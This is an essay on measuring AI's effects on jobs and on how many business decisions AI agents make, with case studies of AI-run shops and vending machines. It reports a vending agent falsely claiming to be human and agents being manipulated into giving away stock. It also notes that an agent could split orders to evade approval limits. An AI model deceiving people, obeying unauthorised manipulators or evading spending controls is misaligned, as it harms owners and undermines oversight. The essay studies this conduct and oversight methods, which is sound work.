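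In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, eight in ten respondents who used AI at work said it had improved their own productivity, but only 37% of respondents said it had contributed to their organization's operating profit. That share was about the same as a year earlier, although more companies were using AI widely. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Employees surveyed by Gallup were more positive. Among those whose organizations had adopted AI, 65% said it had improved their productivity, but just 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

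### What firms say about jobs

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the latest round, from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The results two years earlier were nearly the same.

These percentages are shares of firms, not jobs. If 23 firms each hire one person because of AI and 20 firms each lay off 100, the survey shows slightly more increases than decreases despite a net loss of 1,977 jobs. Tabarrok notes that the answers were similar for firms of different sizes, which makes such a large imbalance less likely but doesn't rule it out.

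Larger companies may be seeing more change. In McKinsey's survey, 14% of respondents at organizations that use AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year. A year earlier, 32% had expected this, and 39% now expect it over the coming year. Firms have predicted their use of AI much more accurately than its effect on their workforce. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and adoption by the end of June matched those plans, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

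### Payroll and vacancy studies

To look for effects that managers don't notice or report, economists score each occupation's exposure to AI and check whether employment has fallen in the more exposed occupations relative to the others. The Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of about 65,000 households, is too small for this with groups as narrow as programmers aged 22 to 25, so researchers have turned to private records of payrolls, job advertisements and careers, many of which Goldschlag reviews.

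The best-known payroll study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025). They used records from ADP, a large payroll company, and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed jobs fell 16% relative to employment of young people in less exposed jobs. If employment in the less exposed jobs had grown by 10%, for example, employment in the exposed jobs would have fallen by about 8%.

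Other researchers have found that the decline started too early for AI to be the original cause. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) used job advertisements from the data company Lightcast. Frank and colleagues (2026) combined unemployment insurance claims with career profiles from Revelio, another data company. In both studies, jobs exposed to AI were already declining before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

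Higher interest rates are another possible explanation. Technology companies, which have many of the jobs most exposed to AI, hired heavily while rates were low, and the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for shocks to each firm, in effect comparing more and less exposed workers at the same employer. This removes the effect of higher rates if they made a company cut all its hiring equally.

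That weakens the interest rate explanation without ruling it out. Training a junior programmer is an investment that takes years to pay off, so a company facing higher borrowing costs might cut junior programmers before other staff. The early start of the decline doesn't rule out AI either, because AI could have prolonged a decline that something else began. If interest rates were the main cause, entry-level hiring in exposed jobs should recover when borrowing becomes cheaper, but if AI was the main cause, the gap should widen as models improve, whatever happens to rates.

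Remote work is another possible explanation, since many jobs that people can do on a computer at home are also exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026) compared the two in Lightcast and Revelio data and found that work-from-home policies predicted declines in early-career hiring more reliably than AI adoption did. Ozimek and Goldschlag (2026) found that the job market had weakened for young people both with and without degrees, which also suggests a broader cause.

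Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) identified firms adopting AI by their job advertisements for people to integrate generative AI into the business, instead of using exposure scores. These firms cut junior hiring. The advertisements are better evidence of adoption than an exposure score, but a firm that posts them may also be reorganizing for other reasons.

Studies of the whole labor market have mostly found little effect from AI. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) found few differences in employment between workers more and less exposed to AI in the Current Population Survey, but Dominski and Lee (2025), using the same survey, linked exposure to higher unemployment and shorter hours. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found no significant change in how workers are distributed across occupations.

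AI could have a large effect on young workers but only a small effect on total employment. If young people in exposed jobs are 2% of all workers, a 16% fall in their employment lowers the total by about 0.3%, which is easy to miss. There is fairly good evidence that entry-level hiring in exposed jobs has weakened, but not that AI is the main reason. The ADP study dates from November 2025, so it can't show any effect of the much more capable agents that arrived in 2026.

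Payroll data also leave out freelancers, and no layoff count includes those who lose work. Stevens used records from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, and found that firms that had relied on online freelance marketplaces spent less there as they spent more on AI.

### Jobs that firms never advertise

A firm can shrink without laying anyone off. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 employees leave every year, and it normally replaces them with graduates. After it adopts AI, it advertises only five jobs.

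| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who leave by choice | 20 | 20 |
| Layoffs | 0 | 0 |
| Jobs advertised and filled | 20 | 5 |
| Employees at the end of the year | 100 | 85 |

The company has 15% fewer employees, but it had no layoffs in either year. Employers have no job loss to report for the 15 graduates it would have hired. Those who keep looking for work count as unemployed, but many have never worked long enough to claim unemployment insurance, so they don't appear in the claims data. Some find other jobs that pay less, so they don't count as unemployed.

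Vacancy data would show 15 fewer job advertisements, but not the reason. The data could look the same if the company had lost customers. To attribute the missing jobs to AI, researchers need to estimate how many people the company would have hired without AI, usually by comparing the company with similar ones that don't use AI.

### Labor's share of income

Labor's share of national income can be a very misleading measure of AI's share of the economy, as the hypothetical firm from the first section shows. The measure is appealing because wages should become a smaller part of national income if AI takes over work from people.

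| What happens | Value added | Wages | Labor's share | AI's share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the work | $6.3m | $5m | 79% | 0% |
| People do all the work, and the firm raises its prices by 10% | $7.3m | $5m | 68% | 0% |
| Agents do 60% of the work | $6m | $2m | 33% | 60% |
| Agents do 60% of the work, and competition cuts revenue to $6.5m | $2.5m | $2m | 80% | 60% |

In the second row, labor's share falls by 11 points without any AI, because the firm has enough market power to raise its prices without losing its customers. In the last row, AI does most of the work, but labor's share is slightly higher than before because the firm's customers get the gain through lower prices.

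Other factors also change the national labor share. Profits usually fall faster than wages in a recession, which raises labor's share for a while. Moving labor-intensive work abroad lowers it, as does growth in industries that need few workers. A change in accounting rules can also lower it. If counting data as investment raised recorded GDP by 3%, a labor share of 60% would drop to about 58% even if nobody's pay changed.

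In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series for American nonfarm businesses, labor's share fell from above 60% in 2000 to below 58% in the early 2010s, long before generative AI. By late 2025 it was about 54%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The time savings workers report could explain only a small part of this decline. If firms had turned savings of 2.2% of hours entirely into lower wage bills, and paid nothing for the AI, labor's share would have fallen by a little over one percentage point. AI could have lowered it further by replacing workers or raising technology companies' profits, but those effects can't be separated from other causes using this series.

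Comparing firms is more informative, but it doesn't show whether AI caused the differences between them. Acemoglu and colleagues (2022) found that American firms using AI paid a smaller share of their value added to labor, but paid higher wages and produced more per worker. Large firms were more likely to use AI, and they may have differed in these ways before they adopted it.

### Proposals for better data

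Goldschlag's essay makes eleven proposals, most of which build on records the government already has. The most useful would link Census Bureau surveys, which record which firms say they use AI, to the bureau's millions of state unemployment insurance records, which show who works where. This would show whether firms that use AI hire fewer people than similar firms that don't. The comparison could reveal jobs that firms never advertised, which a layoff count cannot do.

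The employment records mostly don't list workers' occupations, so they can't show whether a firm replaced its junior programmers with salespeople. Goldschlag suggests taking occupations from tax returns or having states collect them from employers, as Washington State has begun to do. A separate national directory of new hires could make the data more current, because employers must report each hire within 20 days.

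A bipartisan group of senators asked instead for a direct count of hires, job postings and layoffs related to AI. Goldschlag also favors adding AI questions to the government's monthly survey of job openings, but expects firms' explanations to become less reliable. Once a firm has used AI for years and reorganized around it, managers will struggle to say which jobs it affected. The senators' count would also miss postings that firms never made, unless the survey asked about them.

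Other proposals would measure how intensively people use AI. Goldschlag wants the household survey to ask workers which tasks they use AI for and how much. He also wants AI companies to report usage in a standard form and share customer data with statistical agencies under privacy protections. He doubts that the companies know enough about their customers to assign usage to industries on their own, which is one reason to involve the agencies. New, Meyjes and Carson (2025) propose an index of generative AI use by industry.

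The agencies have adopted some of this. The Census Bureau has broadened its main AI question and run two longer supplements on how firms use AI. It also planned to ask about AI spending in the 2025 edition of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey, but by mid-2026 it had published only the 2023 edition, so the answers may take a while to appear. The household survey still had no AI questions when Goldschlag wrote. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan and two bills in Congress would create an AI Workforce Research Hub to coordinate the work. According to the Economic Innovation Group, lawmakers and researchers broadly agree that better data are needed.

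Spending and usage figures would narrow the range of estimates for AI's share of work, but none of the eleven proposals would measure how many of a firm's decisions AI makes.

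## Measuring how many business decisions AI makes

Kulveit and colleagues call for three statistics: AI's share of major corporate decisions, its unsupervised spending, and its share of GDP, counted separately from labor and capital. The first two measure control most directly.

AI needs its own category because national accounts count most of the income from its work as capital income. If labor's share of GDP fell from 60% to 40%, the accounts might not show whether people were directing more machines or AI systems had started directing the machines too.

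People influence the economy because firms need them as workers and customers, and they can also steer it deliberately by striking, boycotting a company or refusing to work in an industry. A strike puts no pressure on a firm that needs no workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms toward handing decisions to AI, since requiring human review will make a firm slower than its rivals. Income statistics might not reveal people's loss of influence, because they could stay rich through shares or government payments.

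In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues thought only a small share of decisions had passed to software, in areas such as product recommendations, trading and logistics. They did not define a "major" decision or explain how to tell whether AI mainly made it. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, note that there are no comparable global data yet on which tasks firms delegate to AI or how often people override it.

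### Heavy use without loss of power

David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* that many such metrics don't distinguish uses of AI that give people power from uses that take it away. For example, if everyone uses AI to write all their code, they may simply be getting more done.

The share of decisions AI makes doesn't measure how much control the owner has. Suppose two shop owners each let an agent choose all their stock, so AI makes 100% of the stock decisions in both shops. One owner can predict roughly what the agent will order next month, and can change the order by changing the instructions. The other learns what the agent ordered only after the stock is in the shop.

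Krueger would therefore add other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI. People may have lost power if they say they have, if they can no longer predict the important features of a system's behavior, or if they approve AI's decisions without really checking them. Having many options gives people little power if they don't know what each option does.

### When the owner signs and the agent decides

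A signature shows who had the right to make a decision, but that may not be who made it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority." Its model describes bosses and employees, but it also fits an owner with an AI agent.

The owner and the agent have to choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike until someone investigates, and at least one would do serious damage, so doing nothing is better than picking at random. The owner finds out which project is best with probability E, and the agent with probability e. An informed owner picks the project she prefers. An uninformed owner approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because on average it is better than nothing. With E = 0.1 and e = 0.9, the results are:

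| Who is informed | Probability | Who in effect decides |
|---|---|---|
| The owner, with or without the agent | E = 10% | The owner |
| Only the agent | (1 − E) × e = 81% | The agent |
| Neither | (1 − E) × (1 − e) = 9% | Nobody, and no project goes ahead |

The owner has the legal right to choose in every case and approves every project that goes ahead, but the agent has picked 89% of those projects (81 of every 91).

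Whether this hurts the owner depends on how closely the agent's preferences match hers. Let B be the profit from her best project, and let α be the fraction of B that she gets, on average, from the agent's choice. Before the cost of her own time:

expected profit = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

If B is $100,000, she can expect $82,900 when α is 0.9 and $34,300 when α is 0.3. She would make $10,000 without the agent, so even the badly matched agent is worth having. The agent decides 81% of cases at either value of α, which illustrates Krueger's objection.

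The model also explains why a sensible owner might check less as agents improve. Being fully informed is worth (1 − α × e) × B to her, because she would get α × e × B without checking. With α at 0.9, that is $55,000 per decision if the agent is informed half the time, but $19,000 if it is informed 90% of the time. If checking a proposal takes $30,000 worth of her time, she should check the first agent's proposals and approve the second's unread.

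Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates also gain real authority when decisions are urgent or when the boss has too much to oversee. An agent that works quickly and produces more proposals than anyone can read creates both conditions. Formal authority can still help an uninformed owner. In one variant of their model, she refuses to approve anything until the agent discloses evidence that rules out the loss-making project. This works only if she can verify the evidence.

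AI can also narrow the options before a person approves one. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) gives the example of a recruiter who reviews an AI-generated shortlist. If AI cuts 200 applicants to five and the recruiter hires one, the recruiter has approved the hire, but AI has made 195 of the 199 rejections.

### What firms say they allow

Official surveys rarely cover automated decisions. One exception is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their AI uses, but full autonomy in only 2%. Semi-autonomous systems make some decisions alone but involve people in critical or ambiguous cases.

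The number of uses can be very different from the number of decisions. Suppose a bank has 50 AI uses. One is a fully autonomous filter that screens a million card payments a day, and each of the other 49 helps staff with 1,000 decisions a day. The filter is 2% of the bank's AI uses but makes about 95% of the decisions that involve AI. The survey also predates the agents that companies use now.

The accounting firm EY (2026) and Oxford Economics asked 1,754 senior business and government leaders about AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41% said their organizations let agents make or approve material business decisions. An organization counts toward that 41% whether its agents have made one such decision or thousands, so the figure doesn't measure the share of decisions that agents make. Only 65% said they could stop an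 agent or revoke its access immediately.

Other surveys give very different results. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited agents to looking up information. But Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports that more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. The surveys covered different industries and used different questions. An AI system that can act on its own may also make no material decisions, for example if it only resets customers' passwords.

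Some surveys also mix current practice with plans. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 56% of respondents from organizations using autonomous agents said they either let agents make some changes to live software without human review or were preparing to within a year. The figure was 75% in July, and the 19-point drop may partly reflect differences in who responded.

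Better controls may lead firms to delegate more. In the EY survey, 6% of respondents, or about 105 organizations, had monitoring, detection and recovery systems covering most or all of their agents. Of these, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the others. A rise in decisions made without prior approval could therefore come from better oversight as well as from neglect.

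None of these surveys covers company leaders well. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI so little that probably few of them left most major decisions to it in early 2026. But they may have relied on reports their staff wrote with AI.

### What agent logs record

Logs show how often people intervene in an AI's decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to take an action, such as running a command, but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

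A high approval rate can come from either careful or careless review. If 97 of every 100 commands are fine, a careful reviewer will approve those 97, but a careless one who rejects three at random will also approve 97.

A low rate of reversals is just as ambiguous. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the agent acts first and the owner can undo the action at a cost. If canceling an order costs $500, the owner will cancel only when the mistake would cost her more than that. She may therefore cancel few orders even if she disagrees with many.

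People can also change how they supervise AI. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had stopped approving each step and instead watched for problems. Tracking only approvals would therefore make it look as if they had given up control.

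The same study examined almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on Claude. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%). Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions without seeing any review that took place later in the customers' own systems. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the results provide little evidence about purchasing or hiring.

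Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Time is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner. An agent can also spend an hour testing software without deciding anything important, or sign a contract in seconds.

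Product settings affect these figures too. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several plans so that an automated check, instead of the user, reviews Claude Code's actions. Later logs will contain fewer human approvals even if users want as much control as before.

### Money spent without supervision

Unsupervised spending seems easier to measure because payments leave records. In the EY survey, 21% of organizations let agents initiate financial transactions and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. These are percentages of organizations, not of dollars, and a person may still have to approve a payment that an agent initiates.

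Many firms would control such spending with a limit on each purchase. Suppose a firm's agents place 10,000 orders a year worth $4m, and a person must approve any order above $1,000. If 9,500 orders average $200 and the other 500 average $4,200, the agents place 95% of orders without approval, but those orders make up only 48% of the spending. An agent could also easily avoid approval by splitting a $3,000 order into four orders of $750, so the firm would need a daily or monthly limit as well.

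A useful statistic would count only payments for which AI chose the supplier, the amount or the timing, and which no person approved while the firm could still get its money back. Counting all unsupervised payments would be too broad, because firms made them before AI. A standing order, for example, pays the rent every month without anyone checking it, but a person chose the building and agreed to the price.

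The total value of an AI's transactions can also overstate how much money it puts at risk. An agent that buys and sells the same $1m of assets 50 times a year makes $50m of purchases without ever having more than about $1m at risk. Anthropic found that trading cryptocurrency for profit was among the most autonomous uses of Claude, but it couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

### Trading and pricing software

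For decades, financial firms have used software to choose individual trades. At a high-frequency trading firm, software places practically every order because people can't react fast enough. People choose the strategy, decide how much money to risk and can switch the system off. Counting decisions would suggest that software controls almost everything, but the firm's success or failure depends heavily on the few choices people make.

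The right to switch the system off helps only if someone understands the problem in time. In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the company more than $400m. Its managers had full authority over the software throughout, but in Aghion and Tirole's terms, E, the probability that the person in charge is informed, was close to zero during those 45 minutes.

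A count of automated pricing decisions doesn't distinguish between software that follows its owner's fixed rule and software that is told only to seek the most profit. Suppose a shop's software changes 10,000 prices a day. If its rule is to charge 1% less than the cheapest rival, but never less than 5% above cost, the owner can work out any price herself. She can't if the software learns by trial and error which prices bring in the most profit.

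Pricing programs can also produce results that no single firm chose. Assad, Clark, Ershov and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that in local German markets with two gas stations, profit margins rose when both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Counting each station's automated decisions would miss this effect, which comes from how the programs respond to each other.

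The economists didn't know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Researchers outside a firm might detect AI control of other decisions in the same way, but they would have to rule out other causes of a sudden change, such as a new manager.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

Krueger proposes detecting rubber-stamping by testing the human reviewer. The tester mixes bad proposals in with the ordinary ones and counts how many the reviewer catches. In a purchasing department, the bad proposals might include an invoice for twice the agreed price or an order from a banned supplier. The payment system should block them even if the reviewer approves them, so the test does no harm. The tester should also count how many good proposals the reviewer rejects, because someone who rejected everything would catch every error.

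If the firm picks decisions for review at random, then:

share of errors stopped = share of decisions reviewed × share of errors caught in review

If a firm reviews 5% of its decisions at random and its reviewers catch 60% of planted errors, they stop only 3% of all errors. If it instead reviews the riskiest 5%, and those contain half of all errors, the same reviewers stop 30%.

The result also gives a rough upper limit for E, since spotting an obvious mistake is easier than knowing which option is best. If E is 3% and e is 0.9, the agent in effect decides 87% of cases.

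Anthropic published a test of this kind in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to use Claude Code in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Even if a person reviewed every command, most of the dangerous ones like these would get through.

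Developers at work might be more careful than the testers, who had little to lose because the projects weren't their own. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more attentive. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing human approval with its automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, wants independent confirmation of some of the company's other security claims but accepts that people review badly, because they get tired of clicking "OK" every few steps.

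Reviewers may do better with fewer, larger decisions, as the 39% rejection rate for plans suggests. But Anthropic didn't plant any bad plans, so users may have rejected many plans as a matter of taste.

A single firm would need to plant many errors to get a reliable result. If its reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. A reply to Krueger's post adds that the test will mostly cover failures that someone expected, and that an organization can fail even when its reviewers catch the error. A reviewer may keep quiet for fear of liability, or managers may respond too slowly. If the firm acts in time on only half of the errors its reviewers catch, the 3% falls to 1.5%.

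### Which decisions matter most

The Bank of England's survey offers one way to weight decisions. The Bank asked firms to rate the materiality of each AI use, based on factors such as the money involved, the number of customers affected and the possible effect on the firm's solvency. Firms rated 62% of uses as low, 22% medium and 16% high. A survey that reported the degree of automation for high-materiality uses alone would come much closer to the statistic Kulveit and colleagues want.

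Another way is to weight each decision by the money at stake, meaning the difference in profit between a good choice and a bad one. An invented firm might have these figures for a year:

| Type of decision | Number | At stake in each | Total at stake | Share that agents decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and price changes | 20,000 | $100 | $2m | 95% |
| Supplier contracts | 50 | $20,000 | $1m | 40% |
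| Loans and new products | 4 | $500,000 | $2m | 0% |

Agents make 95% of the decisions, but only 46% when decisions are weighted by the money at stake. Suppose the owner bases the four largest decisions on the agents' reports, with E at 0.5 and e at 0.9. The agents then in effect decide 45% of those four, and their weighted share rises to 64%.

Many small decisions can also have the same effect as one large decision. If the agents set every price five cents too low and the firm sells ten million units, it loses $500,000, as much as it would lose on a bad new product. It may make more sense to count all the prices set under one instruction as a single decision, and to ask who gave the instruction.

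### Control through goals

A person who makes none of the daily decisions may still have the control that matters. Gondauri and Batiashvili use the term "human sovereignty" for an arrangement in which people remain responsible for setting goals and limits, handling exceptions and the final override, whoever does the work. A taxi passenger has this kind of control, choosing the destination while the driver makes every turn.

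The passenger can also see whether the taxi has arrived, but an owner who tells an agent to maximize long-term profit may not know for years whether it did. That instruction also leaves the agent to decide whom to hire, what to sell and how much risk to take. The owner has more control if the goal is specific and she can check the result.

She could test her control by changing the agent's goal. Suppose she tells it to use local suppliers whenever they charge no more than 5% extra, and predicts which orders will move to them. If nearly all of those orders move within a month, the agent is following her instructions and she understands how it applies them. If few of them move, or many others do, she has less control than her title suggests.

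Competition can limit her control even if the agent does exactly what she wants. If buying locally costs an extra $200,000 a year and the firm's annual profit is $100,000, she can't keep the new instruction for long. A test of the agent alone would not detect this pressure.

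## What businesses managed by AI agents reveal about control

AI agents already manage a few businesses day to day. The best documented are experiments by Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests how AI agents behave as managers. Its agents choose stock, set prices and hire staff, so they make nearly all the routine decisions. But the company's founders still own the businesses and have intervened on important matters.

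### The vending machines

In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic and Andon Labs put the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small vending business in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, named Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers on Slack and set prices. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, began by describing it as "the owner of a vending machine". They included the goal of making a profit, a warning against very large orders, and a rule that Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

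Claudius, an AI agent that ran a vending business at Anthropic, lost money. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius for the job, although the agent had been good at finding suppliers of unusual products.

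For a second phase, the companies gave Claudius newer models, a customer database and better inventory tools, and added machines in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The companies kept changing the system, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from better tools. An ordinary vending business would also have to pay for the engineers' time.

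By August 2025, AI agents made the business decisions for Andon Labs' small network of vending machines, and people restocked the machines for a fee, according to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Staff read almost every customer conversation. They could not read all of the agents' reasoning and messages to each other, so they had other AI agents check these for problems.

### The shop and the café

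Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, opened in April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the brand, the stock, the prices and the opening hours, and hired the staff after phone interviews. Human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

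Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By early August, Andon Market had lost roughly $62,000, according to NBC Palm Springs' *AI may be in charge but its performance review says needs improvement* (2026). That is about $60 for every hour the shop was open, based on the 56 hours a week advertised on its website, though some of the money presumably went on fitting out the shop. A journalist who visited in September found no customers, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

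A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from December 2, shows a screen in the shop with the unexplained figure $26,247.21. If that is total sales, the shop has sold about $3,300 of goods a month. If it is what remains of the $100,000, losses since early August have averaged only about $3,000 a month, down from $15,000 before. A drop that large would be surprising unless Andon Labs has added money or pays some costs from another account.

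Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, managed by an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini, opened in mid-April 2026. By early May the café had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink, according to AP's *The barista is human* (2026). UNB reports that less than $5,000 remained of its budget of over $21,000. Some of that spending would have gone on one-time setup costs, so three weeks of figures can't show whether the business could survive.

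Both agents made mistakes that a person on site would probably have avoided. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the egg order and of the "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas displayed Mona's strangest purchases.

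### Skyfall's plan to buy a company

Skyfall AI, another San Francisco startup, wants to buy an existing business instead of opening one. It plans to spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail company and let its AI run most of it, according to Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*. Its investors include Inovia Capital and Fidelity (Hemmadi, 2026, *Skyfall AI wants to buy a small tech business*). Skyfall announced the plan in July 2026 and does not appear to have completed a purchase by early December.

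The target would be a company run by its owner alone or with up to five employees or contractors. Any workers would receive a "generous departure package" and help finding work, according to BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada*. Skyfall's chief executive, Sam Pasupalak, accepts that its AI can't replace people at managing human relationships. In a five-person company, the owner may be the main reason customers stay.

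### Who holds which powers

In all four cases, the agent manages the business but has few of the powers that usually come with owning one. Some entries below are based on who owns the business rather than on a published contract, and the entries for Skyfall describe a plan.

| | Project Vend | Andon Market | Stockholm café | Skyfall's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the goal | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Skyfall |
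| Held the lease | Anthropic, in its own offices | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | The purchased company |
| Held the bank account | Unclear; Claudius had a balance to spend | Andon Labs; Luna has a card | Andon Labs; Mona has a budget | The purchased company |
| Made contracts | Claudius ordered stock | Andon Labs signed the lease; Luna deals with suppliers | Andon Labs signed the lease; Mona deals with suppliers | The AI, in the company's name |
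| Employed the staff | Andon Labs, for restocking | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Perhaps nobody |
| Could change the instructions | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Skyfall |
| Could stop the agent | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Skyfall |
| Supplied the model | Anthropic | Anthropic | Google | Skyfall |
| Took the profit or loss | Anthropic or Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Skyfall and its investors |

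Andon Labs owns the shop for legal and tax purposes, but the shop's website described it as San Francisco's first "AI-owned boutique" and attributed a quotation to "Luna, Owner". When Sherwood News interviewed Luna, the agent said that it received no salary and that the question of equity was "probably above my pay grade".

*On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name on Andon Market's site, describes dozens of decisions a day on orders, prices and schedules, most of them made without human input. Luna asks "the Board", meaning people, when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. According to The Next Web, every consequential decision has followed a human prompt. Both accounts could be accurate if decisions like ordering greeting cards are not consequential, but Luna's original choices of brand and staff surely were. Neither account includes a full log of decisions.

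Anthropic supplies the model behind Luna, the AI that manages Andon Market. It has no say over the shop's prices or staff, but how it trains the model affects how Luna manages both. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Luna ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in August, The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the screen in KQED's photograph reads Claude Fable 5.2. The employees have therefore worked for at least two different models under the name Luna, which is comparable to a change of manager.

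### How Luna dismissed an employee

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired a member of staff, the first time to its knowledge that an AI boss had done so. Press accounts give this sequence:

1. Six days before hiring the worker, Luna wrote a staff handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal.
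2. Luna then lost track of the handbook. The worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and once, when working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed, which also lists personal purchases on the company card and unauthorized absences from the shop floor.
3. For months, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action under the employment contract.
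4. People at Andon Labs intervened. They told Luna to make "a deep memory search" for its own rules and to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit".
5. Luna proposed a formal warning. After further guidance it recommended dismissal, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*.
6. Luna advised that the news should come in a conversation with a person. Staff at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

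Andon Labs acknowledges that it had to remind Luna to act, but "remind" may understate its part. Asking whether someone is really the right fit suggests that they aren't, and Luna's first proposal, a formal warning, was the next step in its own handbook unless one of the earlier warnings already counted as formal. Who decided on the dismissal therefore depends on what the further guidance contained. Luna may have made the decision if the guidance only pointed to more evidence, but Andon Labs made it if it would have kept asking until Luna chose dismissal.

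Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human manager would have fired the worker much sooner. Andon Labs replayed the case on other models and found that the most advanced reached the same conclusion, while weaker ones were more hesitant. So whether someone keeps a job could depend on which model a firm uses. If the replays included the reminder, though, they show only what models recommend when prompted, not whether they would raise the issue unprompted.

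The approval statistics that companies collect also have this gap. A log of this case would show an AI recommendation followed by a human approval, so the agent would appear to have real authority and the owner would appear only to sign off. The log would not record that people had decided a decision was needed.

Employees disagree about working for Luna. One told Pirate Wires, in *The first human fired by AI* (2026), that it was the easiest job he had ever had and that Luna was "a damn near non-entity". He worried more about the shop's failure to make money than about the firing. Other workers called having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting", according to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*.

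### How control shifts when something goes wrong

Normally, Luna and Mona run their businesses while Andon Labs watches. When something fails, control can pass to the owner, as it did with the dismissal, or to people not listed in the table.

Reporters at the Wall Street Journal manipulated the agent running a vending machine in their office into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot. For a while, customers with no right to set prices were in effect setting them. Project Vend's second phase earned more money but did not fully solve the manipulation problem, and Anthropic still found the agent naive about contracts and impostors.

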